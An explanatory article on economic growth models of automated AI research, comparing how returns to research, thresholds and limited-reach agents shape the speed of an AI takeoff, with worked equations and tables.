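# Growth models of automated AI research: how returns that depend on prior progress shape AI takeoff

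## The feedback loop between AI and AI research

Growth models of automated AI research are equations that relate the pace of AI progress to the research behind it when AI systems do some of that research themselves. Economists developed earlier versions to explain economic growth, and in recent years economists and AI researchers have applied them to AI. In the feedback loop, research improves AI software, which here means algorithms, training methods, data, the programs around a model and anything else that improves AI besides more computing hardware. Better software makes the AI systems doing research more capable, or cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, so they do more research. Part of this already happens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems' share of its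 approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But coding is only part of research, so faster programming may not speed up progress by the same amount. Researchers use growth models to investigate how much faster progress becomes and whether the gains lead to further gains.

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first machine designs a second,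 the second designs a third, and each is a better designer than the one before.

Good's premises imply a series of ever better machines, but not how large each gain is or how long it takes. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the series could go on forever and still amount to little. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a simple example in which each generation improves by half as much as the previous one, and intelligence never exceeds twice its starting level. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) correctly replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But that sum grows too slowly to look much like an explosion, since it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

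The argument therefore depends on rates. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and asked how growth proceeds when a mind reinvests its thinking in improving itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the objection to Good in economic terms: the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the loop.

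### More researchers against harder ideas

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two forces with a toy model that measures progress in imaginary research papers. A fixed stock of computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers.

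Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, three times as many as the first, and the one after that takes eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce doubles every time. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The first takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and each later one 75% as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slow down if each takes more than twice as many.

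In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that captures the same contest, and most models of automated AI research start from it:

rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. By their figures, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. R is research input, the amount of research labour, human or artificial, at work at a given moment. The constant δ is the productivity of a unit of research. It affects how fast progress happens but not whether progress speeds up or slows down.

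The exponent λ accounts for the effort lost when two teams chase the same idea or spend their time coordinating, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in output when input changes by 1%. If λ is 0.5, 1% more research input makes progress about 0.5% faster, and a company has to quadruple its research input to double its pace.

The last symbol, β, stands for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, among them the removal of duplicated text from training data scraped off the web. Nobody can make that discovery twice. The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the absolute rate of improvement into a growth rate:

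growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

When β is above zero, a rise in A lowers the growth rate. With β = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. Steady exponential progress therefore requires a growing research workforce, which is roughly what economists observe. Eth and Davidson point out that the number of researchers grew exponentially over the 20th century while economic growth stayed about constant, which many rival growth models don't easily explain.

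### Three regimes

For the growth rate of A to hold steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of R. That ratio is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Under steady exponential growth, current and cumulative research input double together, so the ratio is the same for both.) If the research workforce doubles every two years and r is 1.2, efficiency doubles every 20 months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues used the same ratio to define "returns to research" in 2020.

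Up to this point R comes from outside the model: companies hire people. Closing the loop takes one substitution. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power for running AI researchers (inference compute). If a software improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same machines run twice as many of them. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, R = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

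growth rate of A = δ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on the sign of λ − β, or equivalently on whether r = λ/β is above or below 1.

When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress "fizzles", as the literature puts it, because each round of improvement adds less research capacity than the next round requires. When r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, even though compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Many authors call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion when AI software alone drives it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts r for AI software at around 1 or slightly higher, which is close enough to 1 to leave real doubt about which side it falls on.

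Suppose β = 1, so that λ equals r, and the first doubling of A takes six months, about the pace that Eth and Davidson estimated for AI software in 2025. At r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time, or 5.2 months for the second. At r = 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next takes about 15% longer, or 6.9 months for the second.

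| Time taken, in months | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Tenth | 20.9 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| First ten together (A grows about 1,000-fold) | 121 | 60 | 35 |

The third doubling at r = 1.2 is only a month and a half quicker than the first, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. By the tenth doubling, the difference is obvious. Because the doubling times in the r = 1.2 column shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − 0.871), or about 7.7 times the first one, which is 46 months in this example. The date at which the equation's solution reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity, and the model must stop applying by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. The claim is that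 the curve might fit for a while, possibly across a very large range of capability, before factors outside the equation dominate.

Progress that fizzles in this sense can still be large. At r = 0.8 and β = 1, it never stops, and A eventually grows as the fifth power of time. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The ceiling in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* requires a hard limit on A, which is a stronger assumption than r below 1 and is not part of Jones's equation.

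The value of r determines whether doubling times shrink or grow, but not how quickly they change. That depends on λ − β, which equals β × (r − 1). With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 7% quicker than the last, and the singularity arrives after about 15 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7. The worked example also needs λ = 1.2, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which the stepping-on-toes effect seems to rule out. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, but Chan and colleagues do not, and their own illustration averages published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Predicting a date with these models requires knowing both parameters, which are harder to measure separately than as a ratio.

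An older dispute can be put in the same terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled an intelligence explosion with two quantities: the effort that goes into improving a system, and the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom neglects the case where recalcitrance rises with intelligence, as it would if a system made the easiest improvements first, and that no explosion follows in that case. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the effort needed for one more unit of A is proportional to A^(β−1), which rises with A when β is above 1, or equivalently when r is below 1. The objection is therefore correct when r is below 1, but whether that holds for AI research has to be measured.

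History has at least one example of the accelerating regime. Forethought uses human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing the population to 6.4 billion by 2000. More people farmed more land and came up with better ways to farm it, so for most of that time a doubling of people led to more than a doubling of output.

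### When what AI adds keeps changing

All three regimes assume that r is constant, but Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually drop below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits. For this reason, Forethought draws accelerating growth as the early part of an S-shaped curve. The drop may also come early, and in some parts of the work before others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, so research can at most double it. They also consider a process with two steps that each use 50 units of compute, where AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. The first improvement looks like the start of an explosion, but the second has little effect. They call this pattern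 a growth spurt.

The constant k in R = kA conceals what I think is the weakest step in most versions of the argument.

The assumption that a better AI system is equivalent to more researchers is safe enough for pure efficiency gains, since halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number that fixed hardware can run. Chan and colleagues call the same assumption potentially questionable for gains in capability. Tadepalli points out that adding up researchers into a single total implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

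The proportionality also leaves out the human researchers, who still do much of the work. Let R be the sum of a fixed human contribution and an AI contribution that grows in proportion to A. The elasticity of research input to A then equals AI's share of the total: if AI supplies 10% of research input, a 1% rise in A adds only 0.1%. The condition for acceleration changes from r above 1 to

r × (elasticity of research input to A) > 1

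which is a simplified form of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive. At r = 1.2 AI has to supply more than 83% of research input before progress accelerates without more people or more compute. Parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI research as human researchers do, falls well short of that. A company whose AI systems add as much as its 1,000 human researchers has reached parity, but the left-hand side of the condition is only 0.6.

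Adding the two contributions treats human and AI labour as interchangeable, and they may not be. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. A high σ means one input easily replaces the other; if σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. Tadepalli sets σ between different research tasks at 0.61. In that model, if AI can do half the tasks and people must do the rest, even unlimited AI labour raises research output to only about six times what the people would produce alone.

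Uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies research output, depends on which output is measured. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, roughly doubled their productivity when programming, an uplift of about 2 on individual tasks. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and the mix of work stays the same, the uplift in total research effort is 1.33. With λ = 0.5, the uplift in the pace of AI progress is about 1.15.

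It is also hard to say how far along AI is, because the level of technology has no natural unit. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which the time horizon of leading models doubled every four to seven months. But doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double research input. Going from two-hour to four-hour tasks may add a great deal if most useful pieces of research take three hours, but almost nothing if they take a week. The returns function describes how much AI adds to the pace of research at each level of progress,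 and its shape can matter as much as the value of r.

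## Gradual, accelerating and threshold returns compared

The simplest models measure AI progress with a single number, so the returns function is one curve. The curve may rise from the start, or stay at zero until AI reaches some level and then jump. Early models assumed a jump, with people doing all the research until the first machine that can improve itself is built, and that machine contributing at full capacity from then on.

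### Two equations with a sudden switch

Yudkowsky's *Sustained strong recursion* (2008) starts from Moore's Law, the trend for computing speed to double about every 18 months. In suitable units of time, the speed v is e^t. Yudkowsky then supposes that the engineers who design the chips are themselves software running on those chips. When the chips double in speed, the engineers think twice as fast. Chip progress now depends on y, the amount of time the engineers have experienced, instead of on the calendar, so v = e^y. And because the engineers experience time at the speed of their chips, dy/dt equals v:

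dy/dt = e^y

The first doubling takes 18 months. The second takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, which is nine months on the calendar, and the third takes four and a half calendar months. All the doublings together take 36 months, or 26 if the engineers move to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling. With continuous upgrades, the solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at date C. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not at all realistic and avoided the harder question, because it includes faster minds but no smarter ones.

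Bostrom's equation, from his book *Superintelligence*, sets the rate of change of intelligence I equal to optimisation power (the effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance. At first all the effort comes from people, at a constant level c. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must fall in proportion as intelligence rises, and the equation becomes dI/dt = c × I. Once the system can work on itself, its own intelligence counts as effort too:

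dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At parity (I = c), the machine contributes as much as the people do, and growth is twice as fast as it would be with the people alone. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses his term "crossover" for a similar point, where much of the optimisation power comes from the AI itself. When I is much larger than c, c hardly matters, and the equation is approximately dI/dt = I².

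This is Yudkowsky's equation in another form. If v = e^y and y grows at rate v, then v grows at rate v², so Bostrom's intelligence follows the same equation as Yudkowsky's chip speed.

Both equations therefore depend on the premise that a fixed human effort yields steady exponential improvement. In Jones's equation, this means β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, doubts the premise even for computer chips, Bostrom's own example, because the industry has put more and more resources into them. He cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, which found that in many industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve. Because effort rose as costs fell, the record is poor evidence of what constant effort would achieve. Forethought's estimate of r for AI software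 is around 1 or slightly higher, far below the infinite value the premise requires. The I² equation is useful for showing how a switch changes a growth curve, but the speed it gives after the switch shouldn't be taken seriously.

### A threshold of adjustable sharpness

The switch itself was the target of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued that AI which radically speeds up AI development will come after AI which speeds it up significantly, and that this in turn will come after AI which speeds it up slightly. SDM (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turned the argument into an equation. It keeps Bostrom's two terms but multiplies the machine's contribution by a returns function f(I), which runs from 0 to 1, and by a constant s:

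dI/dt = c × I + s × f(I) × I²

f(I) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d × (I − I_AGI)))

I_AGI is the level of intelligence that SDM identifies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and f is an S-shaped logistic curve centred on it. SDM uses a logistic curve on the assumption that self-improvement develops like most other technological capabilities. The parameter d sets how abrupt the threshold is. With the threshold at 3 and d = 1, a system at level 1 can apply 12% of its intelligence to improving itself, a system at level 3 can apply 50%, and one at level 5 can apply 88%. With d = 10, these figures are practically 0%, 50% and 100%. An infinite d reproduces Bostrom's switch. The parameter s is the strength of self-improvement, and a value above 1 means that the system puts in more effort than its intelligence alone would supply.

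SDM ran the equation with different values of d and held the rest constant. With lower d, growth rises above the exponential trend earlier and more smoothly. In one set of runs, the system reached the AGI level at time 1.5 with d = 0.5, but only after time 2 with a sudden switch. Changing the human effort or the level needed for AGI mostly moved the curves earlier or later without altering their shape. With s = 0.1, growth after the threshold was much slower, even when the threshold was fairly sharp.

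Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. To apply this test, SDM set s = 5, c = 1, the starting level to 1 and the threshold to 3, and scaled the results so that growth without self-improvement matched the real economy, which doubles about every 23 years. SDM called this an irresponsible assumption, and the parameters were only the second set tried. In the most gradual run, successive doublings took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year. In the run with a sudden switch, SDM counted two doublings of 23 years followed by one of about a year.

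The contrast is a little less sharp than that, because the threshold at 3 falls partway between 2 and 4. Solving the equation directly with a sudden step gives about 14 years for the second doubling. The finding that gradual progress brings AGI sooner has a more serious problem. A logistic curve with a low d is well above zero long before the threshold, so the gradual world is already growing faster at the start. With SDM's settings and d = 0.5, the initial growth rate is 2.3, compared with 1.0 for a sudden switch. Part of the head start therefore comes from the setup and would shrink if both worlds had to match today's observed growth.

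The post's author later noted that the model omits physical limits, which would eventually end any vertical growth. The model also has no scenario in which improvements get so much harder that growth only shifts to a faster exponential and stays there. Dividing f by I adds this scenario by removing the extra factor of I, so the growth rate rises from c to c + s and stops. With c = 1 and s = 5, the doubling time would fall from 23 years to about 4 and remain there, which would change human affairs enormously without being an explosion.

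### How much diminishing returns take away

Hoffman generalises Bostrom's equation, in which α = 2, by letting the rate of change be proportional to I^α for other values of α. This gives the same three regimes as Jones's equation, again divided at 1. Growth is polynomial when α is between 0 and 1, exponential when α is 1, and reaches a singularity in finite time when α is above 1.

A variant separates accumulated research from the intelligence it produces. Let K be all the AI research done so far. The system adds to K at a rate equal to its intelligence, I, where I = K^a. With a = 1/2, doubling intelligence requires quadrupling K, so intelligence grows only linearly even though the system keeps improving itself. With a = 2/3, it grows as the square of time. Growth is exponential only at a = 1. If intelligence instead rises with the logarithm of K, it is still below 17 after a million steps.

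Because almost every activity has diminishing returns, this would count heavily against an explosion if every breakthrough added the same absolute amount, as setting a = 1 assumes. But breakthroughs in software often multiply what came before. A hundred breakthroughs that each add 10% of the original level leave a system 11 times as capable, while a hundred that each add 10% of the current level leave it almost 14,000 times as capable. The multiplying kind gives Yudkowsky's equation again, with K in place of y. Diminishing returns therefore can't be used to judge whether an explosion is likely without specifying what is diminishing and relative to what.

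Over a finite period, a moderate takeoff is possible for a much wider range of α than the threshold at α = 1 suggests. *Recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes Yudkowsky, who once argued from this threshold that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because a moderate takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Growth does divide this way in the long run, except that polynomial growth never flatlines. But if I starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 1 per unit of time, a thousandfold increase takes 8.3 units at α = 0.95, 6.9 at α = 1 and 5.8 at α = 1.05. Only the last of these curves reaches infinity in finite time, but all three are rather alike over the first thousandfold increase.

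### Three rules worked through

The following example is an illustration with convenient numbers, not a forecast. Let x be AI progress measured in years at the human-only pace, so that x = 3 is the state of the art that people would have reached after three years without any help from AI. People contribute one year of progress per year, and AI contributes a further u(x):

dx/dt = 1 + u(x)

The unit already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because a year of progress is defined as what people alone would have achieved in that year. The uplift in the pace of AI progress is 1 + u, and AI reaches parity with people at u = 1. Under every rule, u is 4 when x is 4, so at that point AI contributes four times as much as people do and progress runs at five times the human-only pace.

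| Years until | Gradual: u = x | Accelerating: u = x²/4 | Threshold: u = 0 below x = 4, then 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.69 | 1.57 | 4.00 |
| x = 4 | 1.61 | 2.21 | 4.00 |
| x = 8 | 2.20 | 2.65 | 4.80 |
| Infinite x | never | 3.14 | never |

The gradual rule, dx/dt = 1 + x, has the solution x = e^t − 1. Parity requires x = 1, which occurs at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. The accelerating rule has the solution x = 2 tan(t/2). It reaches parity at x = 2, when t = π/2, and x goes to infinity as t approaches π. Under the threshold rule, progress runs at a rate of 1 for four years and then at 5, so going from x = 4 to x = 8 takes 0.8 years instead of the four it would take at the original rate.

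All three rules match at the moment when x = 4, but their dates for parity differ by more than three years. Progress is faster at first under the gradual rule because AI does more work under it when x is low. The accelerating rule overtakes it after about 2.9 years, when both have produced roughly 17 years of progress, and diverges a few months later.

The exponents can be interpreted using Jones's equation if the number of human researchers is fixed, λ = 1 and AI's contribution is proportional to A. Without AI, people would increase A^β linearly over time, so A would grow as x^(1/β). Because λ = 1, the exponent 1/β equals r, and AI's contribution is proportional to x^r. The gradual rule corresponds to r = 1 and the accelerating rule to r = 2. With r = 1.2, which is closer to Forethought's estimate, parity would come at 0.90 years if u(4) were still 4. No fixed value of r produces the threshold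 rule, which needs a jump in how much research a given level of AI can do. The threshold could exist because AI cannot yet do certain indispensable tasks, or because finding its mistakes takes as much time as its work saves, leaving no net benefit.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", a term they reserve for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. By their definitions, the gradual rule produces only the acceleration, and the accelerating rule produces both. The threshold rule produces neither after the jump, because the pace stays at 5. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly cautions that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop sustains itself. In that model, whether the loop sustains itself depends on how strongly a small gain in capability feeds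 back into further gains, compared with how fast the work gets harder. After the threshold, progress is five times as fast as before, but a small further gain in x does not change the pace.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how differently the dates respond.

| Changed assumption | Years to parity | Years to x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, twice as strong (u = 2x) | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| Gradual, half as strong (u = x/2) | 1.39 | 3.22 |
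| Accelerating, twice as strong (u = x²/2) | 1.11 | 1.97 |
| Threshold at x = 4, twice as strong afterwards (u = 8) | 4.00 | 4.44 |
| Threshold at x = 5, strength unchanged (u = 4) | 5.00 | 5.60 |

Doubling the strength of the gradual rule halves the time to parity. Under the accelerating rule, the same change cuts it by only 29%, because the date depends on the square root of the strength. Under the threshold rule, the strength after the threshold does not affect when parity arrives. Even with infinitely strong AI, reaching x = 8 would take at least four years, because people must make the first four years of progress by themselves. Moving the threshold by a year of progress moves parity by exactly a year. A forecaster who believes in gradual returns should therefore measure how much AI helps now, while one who believes in a threshold should try to find where it lies.

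The rules differ less in how far a leading developer pulls ahead. One reader of SDM's post objected that the two camps really disagreed about whether a single project would outrun the world, not about how long the takeoff would last. SDM replied that a sudden jump in self-improvement would let one project pull away, but so would a steep enough continuous curve. The example supports this if we assume that one developer starts three months ahead of another and the second learns nothing from the first. When the follower reaches x = 4, the leader is ahead by 1.25 years of progress under the threshold rule, 1.42 under the gradual rule and 1.68 under the accelerating rule. The lead under the threshold rule is the smallest, but it opens in the shortest time and without warning.

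### What an observer sees before the threshold

Half a year into the example, progress runs at 1.65 times the human-only pace under the gradual rule and 1.07 times under the accelerating rule. Under the threshold rule, it stays at the human-only pace until AI crosses the threshold. A careful observer could tell the gradual rule from the other two, but only because the example fixes the strength of each rule in advance. In practice, nobody knows those strengths, and they have to be estimated from the same measurements used to identify the rule.

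Suppose that after one year's worth of progress, at x = 1, AI adds 10% to the pace (u = 0.1). This observation fits a gradual rule with u = 0.1x, an accelerating rule with u = 0.1x², and a threshold rule in which u stays at 0.1 until x = 4 and then jumps to 4.

| AI's contribution, u | Gradual | Accelerating | Threshold at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Three months later | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
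| One year later | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Years from now to parity | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The gradual rule now reaches parity last, four and a half years after the accelerating rule, because the curves have to agree about the present. It came first when they had to agree at x = 4. Gradual returns therefore bring AI's impact forward only when the curves are made to meet in the future rather than today. The threshold column shows just one of many threshold curves that fit. Putting the jump at x = 2 would bring parity in under a year, and putting it at x = 20 would delay it by 17 years, with the same 10% visible at the start in each case.

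After three months, the gradual and accelerating rules differ by about four percentage points in the pace of progress, far less than the uncertainty in current estimates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research by January 2026, which implies an uplift in research labour of between 1.33 and 2. If the whole uplift carried over to the pace of progress, u would lie between a third and 1, and 1 is already parity. Consistent measurements over a year can separate gradual from accelerating returns, because by then one curve has risen to 0.22 and the other to 0.52. They can't rule out a threshold that hasn't been reached yet, because a threshold doesn't affect the data below it.

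Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moore's Law. As long as engineers think at a constant speed, the time they experience rises in step with calendar time, so a law based on either one fits the historical record equally well. The two laws predict very different futures once the engineers run on chips. Since the data didn't favour either law, he chose the one based on experienced time because of his beliefs about causes.

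Changing researchers' tools and measuring the effect can reveal more than observing a trend. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which engineers at the chip maker Intel are given computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time of 18 months would change by about a month in either direction, so the feedback loop through Intel's own computers was weak. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed. He estimated that the length of a design cycle scaled closely with computing power, and that chips from ten years in the future would let engineers run cycles hundreds of times faster, although developing the manufacturing process might not speed up at all. If informed people can differ that much about a tool already in use, the starting value of u is also uncertain. Even the best possible experiment comparing progress with and without today's AI would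 give only one point on the returns function, not its shape.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that it may be hard to detect extreme explosion scenarios in advance or to rule them out. It also finds that existing evidence, including benchmark results, is not enough to forecast automated AI research. It notes that what the public knows depends almost entirely on patchy voluntary releases by companies.

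Sometimes a process appears to have a threshold only because people are watching the wrong quantity. According to a comment on *Continuity assumptions*, a process may look continuous only in hindsight, once somebody learns which variable to follow. For example, a chart of fission events caused by people would have been almost flat until December 1942, when the first reactor went critical in Chicago. Enrico Fermi's team were not surprised, because they had measured neutron activity as the pile grew and had a theory that related those readings to the critical size. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI research, so an observer who sees u stay low cannot tell whether the threshold is near, is far away or does not exist.

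### One number for intelligence

All of these models reduce intelligence, or AI progress, to one quantity, and critics have objected to that from the start. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how little he says about what intelligence is. The objection also applies to the mathematics. If a quantity I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the equations don't determine which of the two should be called "intelligence". Whether growth is steady or explosive can therefore depend on the choice of scale. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* went further, calling it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something.

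The modellers mostly accept the description but deny that it invalidates their models. SDM said that "capability" stands for whatever makes self-improvement possible, and that treating it as one dimension is a very rough approximation. *Modelling Continuous Progress* was meant to show how two sets of assumptions lead to different curves, and a rough quantity may be enough for that. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defends simple models that go to infinity on similar grounds. Kapitza's 1996 model of world population described growth accurately over a limited period, and such a model can also indicate when a trend is about to change.

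This is a fair defence of comparing shapes, but a weaker one of predicting dates. Measuring progress in years at the human-only pace answers the complaint about scale, because a year is the same length for everybody, but beyond a certain point nobody can say how long people alone would have taken. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a 2025 forecast that is now out of date, used much the same unit. It put 19 years of human-only work between an AI that surpasses the best human researchers and one that is vastly better than them, and a further 95 years between that and an AI much better than people at everything. Its returns function was a short table that set progress at 25 times the human-only pace at the first of these milestones, 250 times at the second and 2,000 times at the third. The 19 years of work would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25, but less than four months if the multiplier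 climbed smoothly to 250 on the way.

But the forecast's 80% confidence intervals were 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. Applying the same multipliers to the first interval alone gives a range of two weeks to six years, rather than "less than four months".

Tadepalli objects instead that the single number merges efficiency with capability, meaning the range of research tasks that AI can do. A system that becomes ten times cheaper to run without learning any new task is much more efficient but no more capable. A one-number model has to represent both efficiency and capability with a single value of x, so it gives them the same effect on the pace of research.

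## Agents that can find only the easier improvements

More copies of an AI researcher can do more of the same kind of work, but there may be ideas that none of them can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this limit by replacing the single measure of progress with two, one for the improvements that AI can find and one for the rest.

In the model, possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. An agent, meaning an AI system that works through a task on its own, is cheap and fast but can reach only the apples below its height. The low apples are the improvements that are easy for the agent, which may not be the ones that are easy for people. Adding more agents gets the low apples picked sooner but doesn't bring higher ones within reach.

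share of apples remaining = h × e^(−p_H × S_H − p_A × S_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−p_H × S_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. S_H and S_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and p_H and p_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

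Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and that p_H = 0.01 and p_A = 0.1. For the same money, the agent then finds the apples within its reach ten times as fast as people do.

| Units spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 20 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 50 | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 100 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

Agents do better than people on small budgets, but people overtake them at about 34 units. Raising the agents' budget from 50 units to 100 adds only 0.2 percentage points. METR (2026) uses the model to explain why a company whose agent outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget can't double its gain by running the agent twice, because the second run searches branches that the first has already cleared.

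The best plan is to pay for agents until an extra unit spent on people would find just as many apples, and to pay for people from then on. Cunningham and Shetty solve for the amount to spend on agents before switching:

S_A = (1 ÷ p_A) × ln[h × (p_A − p_H) ÷ ((1 − h) × p_H)]

In the example it is 13.5 units, however large the total budget. By then the agents have picked 22% of the apples, which would have taken people 25 units of work. After that, each unit of human work still removes about 1% of the remaining apples. If people normally do 10 units of work a year, the agents have put progress two and a half years ahead, and it stays that far ahead. The pace of progress rises briefly and then returns to what it was, unlike under the threshold rule in the previous section, which raised the pace permanently.

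A new model that can find harder improvements sets off another burst of progress. If one arrived every year and each found improvements worth a year of human work, the pace of progress would double for as long as such models kept arriving. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because companies release models in quick succession. Human discoveries may also create new improvements that agents can find, and AI helps people with their own research as well as working alone.

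The shape of the tree varies between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty illustrate this with diagrams they call "very heuristic". They draw pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, with more of its apples high up. Testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive run, so careful thought matters more. They draw elicitation, which means getting better results from a finished model through better prompts or a better program around it, with more low apples because an agent can try many variations cheaply.

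Agents whose returns fade quickly can still be worth much more than they cost. *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) considers a company that keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. Total value divided by total spending then equals 1 divided by the elasticity of value to spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, $1 million spent on agents produces $2 million of value, and at 0.2 it produces $5 million. The amount a company spends on agents is therefore a poor guide to how much they contribute.

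### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The best data on the model come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified each record by how deep its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

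Agents that can find only the easier improvements may have less to find than this suggests. Most of the early records used techniques from published research, so other people had already done the hard thinking. A third of the records since January 2025 relied on ideas invented within the contest.

Four records are credited to both an AI system and a person. All four are shallow to moderate, as the model predicts, but METR points out that a few recent human records chosen at random would look much the same. One of the AI systems also noticed that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

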